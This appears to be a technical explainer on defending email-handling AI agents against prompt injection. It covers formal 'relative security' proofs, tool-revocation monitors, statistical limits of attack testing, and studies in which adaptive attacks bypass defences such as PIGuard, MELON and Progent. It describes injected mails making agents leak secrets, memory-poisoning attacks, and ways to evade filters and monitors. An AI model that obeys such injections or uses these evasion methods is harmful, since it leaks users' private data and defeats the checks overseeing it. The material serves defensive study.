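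An assistant that handles one mail after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while the old mail is still in the model's context, the model can obey that mail later and send out a new secret. Starting a fresh session for each mail solves this, provided nothing from the old mail survives. In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT known as SpAIware, a malicious page got the model to save an instruction in its long-term memory, which ChatGPT loaded into every later conversation. The theorem applies again if the monitor treats loading the memory as another untrusted read.

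### Meetings, reset codes and approvals

Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small agents, each designed to isolate one security question. In many cases, a "secure" verdict applies only to the attack in the example.

In Meeting Reply, the plan reads the user's calendar and one mail, and sends back the calendar if the mail is a meeting request. The attacker's mail isn't a request, but it says "send your calendar", and the model follows the instruction. If the user is free on Thursday in one run and on Friday in the other, the attacker receives different calendars, so this is a leak. The reference agent ignores the instruction, but it would have sent the same two calendars in reply to a genuine meeting request. It therefore has the same leak, so Meeting Reply is relatively secure. The assistant did something the user hadn't authorised, but the attacker could have learned as much by asking for a meeting.

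Reset Code is the same agent, except that it also holds a private reset code from another task. The injection tells it to include the code in its reply, so two runs with the codes 4410 and 8852 produce different messages. No mail can make the reference agent send the code, so only the real agent has this leak, and relative security fails. Relative security also fails under the attack on the fixed-reply rule, assuming the plan picks a time from the calendar alone. The reference agent never lets the balance affect the meeting time, so offering the third or fourth time depending on the balance is a new leak, even though both times are on the list.

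In Tool Approval, the agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that the user has approved, and sends it. Each approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. If the model follows an injected instruction after the user approves the reply but before the agent sends it, the monitor allows the injected message, which contains the user's private data. The reference agent never sends that data, so relative security fails. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

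Call Approval permits only the exact message the user approved. Suppose the user approves the reply "Friday", and an injection makes the model try to send the user's payday first. If payday is Monday, the monitor blocks the injected call, and the planned reply goes out as usual. If payday is Friday, the injected message matches the approved one, so the monitor allows it and then blocks the planned reply because the approval has been used. In both cases, the attacker receives one message containing "Friday". An attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages learns nothing new, so the agent is relatively secure against them. But the message goes out one step earlier when payday is Friday, so the agent leaks whether payday is Friday to an attacker who can see the timing.

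The event-level result for Call Approval holds for every injection that uses the sending tool, as long as the model eventually stops obeying the injection. However, it assumes that the approved reply is a trusted input, one the attacker can't influence. In the mail assistant, the model drafts the reply after reading the attacker's mail, so the draft may already reveal something about the account balance when the user approves it.

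Other criteria give different results for some of these agents. Noninterference and explicit secrecy, the property proved for FIDES, both reject Meeting Reply because it sends out the calendar. A policy that allows the calendar to be released accepts it. Relative security also detects some implicit flows that explicit secrecy does not cover. For example, it rejects an agent that reveals a private note by choosing between two fixed messages, if the choice depends on the note only because of an injection.

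The whole theory and all the examples have proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, totaling about 31,600 lines in 89 files. Dongol generated the proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Isabelle checked every proof, and Dongol compared every definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version.

### What relative security leaves out

Dongol's framework excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. This rules out FIDES and the mail assistant in its original form. The framework also excludes tools whose answers depend on what the agent sends them. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine can choose its answer after seeing a query that contains the user's data.

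Relative security also doesn't rule out harmful actions that leak nothing. An injection could make the assistant delete the user's mail or pay the attacker's bill without revealing a secret. Builders need separate rules for these actions, enforced, for example, by a monitor that checks the recipient of each payment.

Relative security needs no release policy because the plan takes its place. If a faulty planner writes a plan that sends the whole calendar when one free time is enough, the reference agent sends it too, so comparing the two agents shows no violation. Builders can guard against this by proving a limit on what the plan discloses, using a function δ in the same way as d in the earlier formula. Dongol proves that any such limit on the reference agent also holds for a relatively secure agent, so builders can check the limit on the reference agent without considering injections.

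The event-level attacker definition can miss leaks because it compares two runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next. Suppose an injection makes the agent send an extra message when a secret is 0 and none when it is 1. A real recipient could tell the two cases apart by counting messages, but the definition doesn't report a leak because it never compares the two runs. This matters less for the theorem about revoking tools, because its proof matches each run to a reference run with exactly the same messages.

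A monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, since neither the agent nor the reference agent can reveal anything. Removing a tool, however, can make an agent lose relative security. Suppose the plan mails a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also makes the agent fetch a web address containing the same secret. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the builders revoke the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, but the injected fetch still does. Relative security then fails, even though the attacker learns no more than before.

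An agent can also be secure with either of two tools but insecure with both. Consider an agent that knows the user's account number. If it can read mail but not fetch web pages, it has no way to send the number out, and if it can fetch pages but not read mail, no injection reaches it. With both tools, an injection in an email can make it leak the number by fetching a page. Builders therefore can't approve tools one at a time.

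An agent can satisfy the basic definition while disclosing a whole secret, even where the task reveals at most one bit per query. Suppose the plan lets a sender guess the user's four-digit code and answers only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the code itself. The sender could already distinguish any two codes, say 7294 and 1058, through the plan by guessing one of them. The reference agent therefore has a matching leak for every pair of codes, so the agent satisfies the definition. But a sender may need thousands of guesses to find the code through the plan, while the injection reveals it in one attempt.

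Dongol fixes this with a stricter version called uniform relative security. It requires a rule that turns each attacker input into the input the reference agent receives, and the rule must be chosen before anyone knows the secrets. In the guessing example, the rule must use one guess, such as 7294, and the reference agent then gives the same answer for 1058 and 3321. The injection distinguishes those two codes, so the agent fails the stricter version. The method used to prove the theorem about revoking tools also proves this version, since the reference agent there receives exactly the same content as the real one.

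## Testing against attacks and the meaning of complete coverage

Dongol's theorem about revoking tools covers every email an attacker could write, but most builders have no such proof. They test the assistant against a set of attacks and report how many succeeded. How strong a security claim that number supports depends on what share of possible attacks the set covers and who chose the set.

### What complete coverage would have to enumerate

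To claim that they have covered every attack on the mail assistant, builders need to account for:

- every channel through which an outsider's text can reach the model, such as mail bodies, subject lines, senders' display names, attachments, calendar invitations, and notes saved from earlier conversations
- every input an attacker could put into those channels, including series of mails in which each one depends on the last reply
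- every outcome that counts as harm, from a broken invariant to a single leaked bit
- everything the attacker can observe, including the number and timing of replies and any visible refusals

A gap in any of these undermines the claim, however many tests the builders run. A tester who tries a million mail bodies learns nothing about attachments. If the tester counts an attack as successful only when the secret code appears in a reply, they would record the earlier five-mail attack, which read the code from five meeting times, as five failures.

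Builders can't list these inputs one by one, just as they couldn't test every input to the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts that are 100 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

AgentDojo's original 629 security cases would be about one in 10⁴⁶⁷ of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible emails. If the attacker sends two such emails, the number of possibilities is squared, to about 10⁹⁴⁰.

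Testers of ordinary software have the same problem and solve it by grouping inputs. If a program treats all payments below £1,000 alike, one payment tests the whole group. This also works for the assistant's harness, which treats all outputs alike if they parse into the same tool call. But nobody knows how to group texts so that a language model treats each group alike. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, addressing the model by the wrong name roughly halved an attack's success rate.

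A team that runs all 949 cases in the current AgentDojo has covered 100% of a published list. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how many of the possible attacks the team has covered. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that evaluations must consider the diversity of attacks as well as their success rate, and presents a generator designed to find substantially different attacks instead of copies of one that works. A more varied list is better, but it still contains only the attacks its generator could produce.

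### What a clean test supports

Suppose a defended agent resists all 629 attacks. If the cases were independent and each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁶²⁹. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.5%.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.5%. The 95% bound after n clean trials is about 3/n.

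For Randori, the LLMbda agent that failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which two or fewer successes would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹²⁹⁶ + 1296 p (1 − p)¹²⁹⁵ + (1296 × 1295 / 2) p² (1 − p)¹²⁹⁴ = 0.05.

This again gives about 0.5%, so two failures in 1,296 trials support nearly the same bound as no failures in 629, if the trials are independent.

The 1,296 runs were not independent. They consist of 144 pairs of a user task and an attack, each run three times on each of three models. A pair that fails once is more likely to fail again, and both failures came from the same pair. Garby and colleagues therefore base their confidence intervals on pairs. For the 47 pairs in which the attack depended on the label checks, they calculate that even a perfect score would show only that the resistance rate is at least 92.4%.

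AgentDojo's 629 cases are related too, because they combine only 27 attack goals with different user tasks. If all cases with the same goal had the same outcome, a test in which no attack succeeded would count as only 27 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 0.5% to about 10.5%. The correct bound is probably somewhere between the two. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), which tests a defence against forged notes in an agent's memory, reports no successes in 300 adaptive attacks and an upper bound of 1.3%. But the 300 trials were 20 repetitions of each of 15 combinations of attack and scenario. Counting each combination once would give a bound of about 18%.

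Even if the test cases were independent, the bound would apply only to attacks drawn in the same way. A test estimates the average success rate of the kind of text the tester tried, whereas an attacker looks for the text most likely to succeed. If one text in a thousand always works and the rest never do, a test of 629 randomly chosen texts has about a 53% chance of finding no successes (0.999⁶²⁹ ≈ 0.53). An attacker who found one of the working texts would succeed every time.

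Test results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.02%, but the attacker used the results of earlier attempts to develop new ones. A check that searches replies for the account number would also miss leaks through the choice of meeting time.

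### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

Testers can get closer to the worst input by searching for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched for such inputs against twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers.

Their automated attacks generate texts, score each one against the defended model, and base the next batch on the best ones. One version trains a language model to write better attacks. Another has a language model rewrite the most successful texts so far, and a third uses the target model's parameters to calculate which changes would help. Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the team chose the method it expected to work best, and it didn't restrict the attacker's computing power.

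| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks off parts of the text, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
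| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other defences address prompt injection.

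Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Adaptive attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time, even when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

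Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. Some of their attackers also had information that a stranger sending an email wouldn't have, such as a detector's confidence score for each attempt. The results show that someone with enough skill and computing power can beat these defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would. All twelve defences try to make the model resist attacks or to detect them. Unlike Progent and CaMeL, none enforces a separate policy on which actions the agent may take.

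### The June 2026 test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, would hold up better. They didn't help create Progent, but they work for LaunchSafe, which uses the same approach in its security products for agents, so a good result for Progent is also good for their business.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace settings, paired them with every attack goal, and ran the 160 pairs three times under each condition. Their adaptive attack targeted the one part of Progent that depends on a language model, the step that updates the rules during a run. They tried to make the attacker's action look like a harmless part of the task so that the model would add it to the permitted calls.

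| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the attack success rate to about a sixth of its original level, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The difference between the two attacks was small, with about 17 successes in 480 runs for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one.

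Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack did worse because disguising the action also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. It is consistent with the Progent paper, which reported rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, but both teams designed their own attacks.

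The workspace figures can't be used to judge whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack succeeded there even without it. In one case the team examined, the model read the injected instruction but only answered the user's question. Excluding workspace, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%. Results varied little between the three runs, but all three used the same cases, with the model's randomness set to zero. The repetition shows that others could probably reproduce the figures, but it didn't test any new attacks.

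The protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues list other limits of their test. They tried only one adaptive attack text and left out the travel setting because the small model got stuck in long loops, and the work has not been peer reviewed. They also didn't try attacks that use the model's parameters, or attacks that succeed using only calls the rules already allow. The second kind seems more worrying for a monitor, and the earlier attack on the fixed-reply rule was an example of it.

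### Broader adaptive tests

At least two published studies have tested policy-based monitors against adaptive attacks, although *guardscope* (2026) describes the LaunchSafe study as the only one. Another is *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which attacked ten defences, including Progent and CaMeL, on five models. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an attack text, receives only the number of times the text succeeded, infers what kind of defence might be in place, and tries again. It has six rounds per attack goal. This attacker is much weaker than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, and its abilities are closer to a stranger's.

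The table shows results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a 2026 model, on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Success of the standard attack | Success of AutoDojo's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| DataFilter | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| PIGuard | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
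| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

DataFilter and PIGuard did very well against the standard attack but lost most of that advantage once the attacker adapted. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0%. The rates for Progent and CaMeL changed little on any of the five models, with Progent's going from 8.2% to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini.

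AutoDojo's rate is sometimes lower than the standard attack's, usually because Ma and colleagues required every attack text to be new. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher rate is the fairer one. They also developed their attacks on Progent with one helper model writing its rules and tested them with another, which probably made those attacks less effective. They report single estimates without confidence intervals.

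More information didn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model the reason each attempt had failed and its PIGuard score, success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting past PIGuard and wrote texts that the agent was less likely to follow. Narisetty and colleagues suspected the same trade-off in their own attack, and this result makes their explanation more plausible.

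The result also depends on how much the user leaves open. Attacks on PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole action, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases, but a higher rate makes sense because once the user has delegated the decision to a document, a false bill is enough for an attack to succeed, as in the attack on Randori.

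Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent, yet AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded in 12.7% of cases. A defence isn't much use if it stops attacks mainly by preventing the agent from doing its tasks. *MetaPI* (2026) similarly found that no existing defence performed well on both usefulness and security in its adaptive tests with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

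The quality of a monitor's policy also limits how well it protects. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents another defence that restricts an agent's actions, and tests it against an attacker that refines its texts over many attempts. No attack succeeded with ideal policies supplied for each task, but when a language model selected the policies, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios.

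### What happens when an attacker tries again

Most success rates are for one attempt, but an attacker can easily send another email. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ. For ten attempts, this gives about 38%, which is close to the measured figure. For a hundred attempts, it gives 99%, which is far above the measured figure.

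One explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The expected rates are then

| Attempts | Measured | All targets equally hard | Two kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The second model fits almost exactly, though three data points can't rule out others. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as approaching certainty with repeated attempts, but it may level off below that if some targets resist every attempt. Either way, treating "4.7%" as the risk to a deployed assistant would badly underestimate it, because an attacker who can send a hundred emails has a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

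Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that injections people wrote for a public competition run by the company Gray Swan succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude by autumn 2026. But these are again fixed attacks, developed against other models. The paper's own attacker is a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for injections that work. Its strongest versions still succeeded against the most robust models, and more capable models made better attackers.

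Persistent attacks also worked against other recent models. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, even with their default safety settings on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all its secrets, but took longer.

### Theoretical limits on filtering

Two theoretical results give reason to doubt that any filter could recognise every harmful text, but they rely on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

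*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filtering a model's output by its meaning is impossible in general because models can follow instructions. For example, an attacker can ask a model to encode its answer, and a filter without the key cannot recover the meaning. This argument holds only if the model can do the encoding and the attacker can decode the result. The paper also shows that whether an output is permissible can be undecidable, a result with the same limits as Rice's theorem.

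The first argument does not apply to a filter that judges only the form of a text, such as the fixed-reply rule. But *LLM Censorship* describes another problem, mosaic prompting, that affects both kinds of filter. An attacker obtains several outputs that are each permissible and combines them into something that isn't. The five meeting times that together revealed a four-digit code are an example.

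*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies filters that screen a model's input. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. An attacker hides the harmful request in such a puzzle. A model with enough time can solve it and read the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the puzzle from harmless random-looking text.

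The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also requires the filter to run significantly faster than the model, and the harmless prompts to be varied enough to hide a puzzle among them. Finally, it proves only that some model can be attacked this way, not that every model can. A builder could avoid the result by using a filter as powerful as the model, but that would take a lot of compute, and the filter would then be a language model that an attacker could try to manipulate. The detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study were mostly small and needed little compute, as is usual for filters.

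Neither result limits a monitor that checks actions. To enforce the no-send rule, the harness has to track whether the assistant has read outside mail, but it doesn't have to detect whether that mail was malicious.

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have reached similar conclusions from experience. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection, and advised builders to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Both statements concern attacks on the model, so they are compatible with a proof that a particular assistant can't send mail after reading a stranger's message, even if the stranger has taken complete control of its model.

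### How a theorem covers every attack in its model

A proof can cover 10⁴⁷⁰ texts because it treats the text as a variable and uses no facts about it. The proof of the fixed-reply rule, for example, holds whatever the mail says, so an attacker cannot find a mail that breaks the rule.

Dongol treats the model's behaviour as a variable too. The theorem about revoking tools holds for every behaviour that meets its conditions, including the behaviour of future models and responses to attack wordings nobody has thought of yet.

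Three of Dongol's small agents show what a test could miss. Each reads a stranger's mail and a secret, and each gives up its sending tool at some point:

- Late Fence reads the mail, then the secret, and then gives up the tool. An injection can send the secret just before the tool goes.
- Middle Fence reads the mail, gives up the tool, and then reads the secret. That secret is safe, but an injection can still send private data already in the agent's memory.
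- Early Fence gives up the tool before it reads the mail, so no injection can use it.

Suppose a tester tries Late Fence with a model that obeys injections only at the end of a run. Every attack fails because the tool is no longer available by then, and the tester reports an attack success rate of 0%. A different model, or an updated version of the same one, might obey immediately and leak the secret. The proof for Early Fence covers every moment when the model could obey, so it still holds if the model is replaced.

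The theorem applies only within its attacker model. For instance, one of its conditions is that secrets don't affect whether the model follows an instruction. A real model with the account balance in its context might follow an instruction only if the balance is high, and an attacker could exploit this even if the proof is correct.

A theorem's assumptions therefore involve the same four kinds of item that a tester would have to list: inputs, channels, harms and observations. The theorem can replace the impossible list of inputs with a condition such as "any text", but builders still have to identify the other three themselves. If they prove that no mail can make the assistant leak the account number, and later let it read comments on shared documents, the proof remains correct for mail but doesn't cover attacks that arrive in comments.
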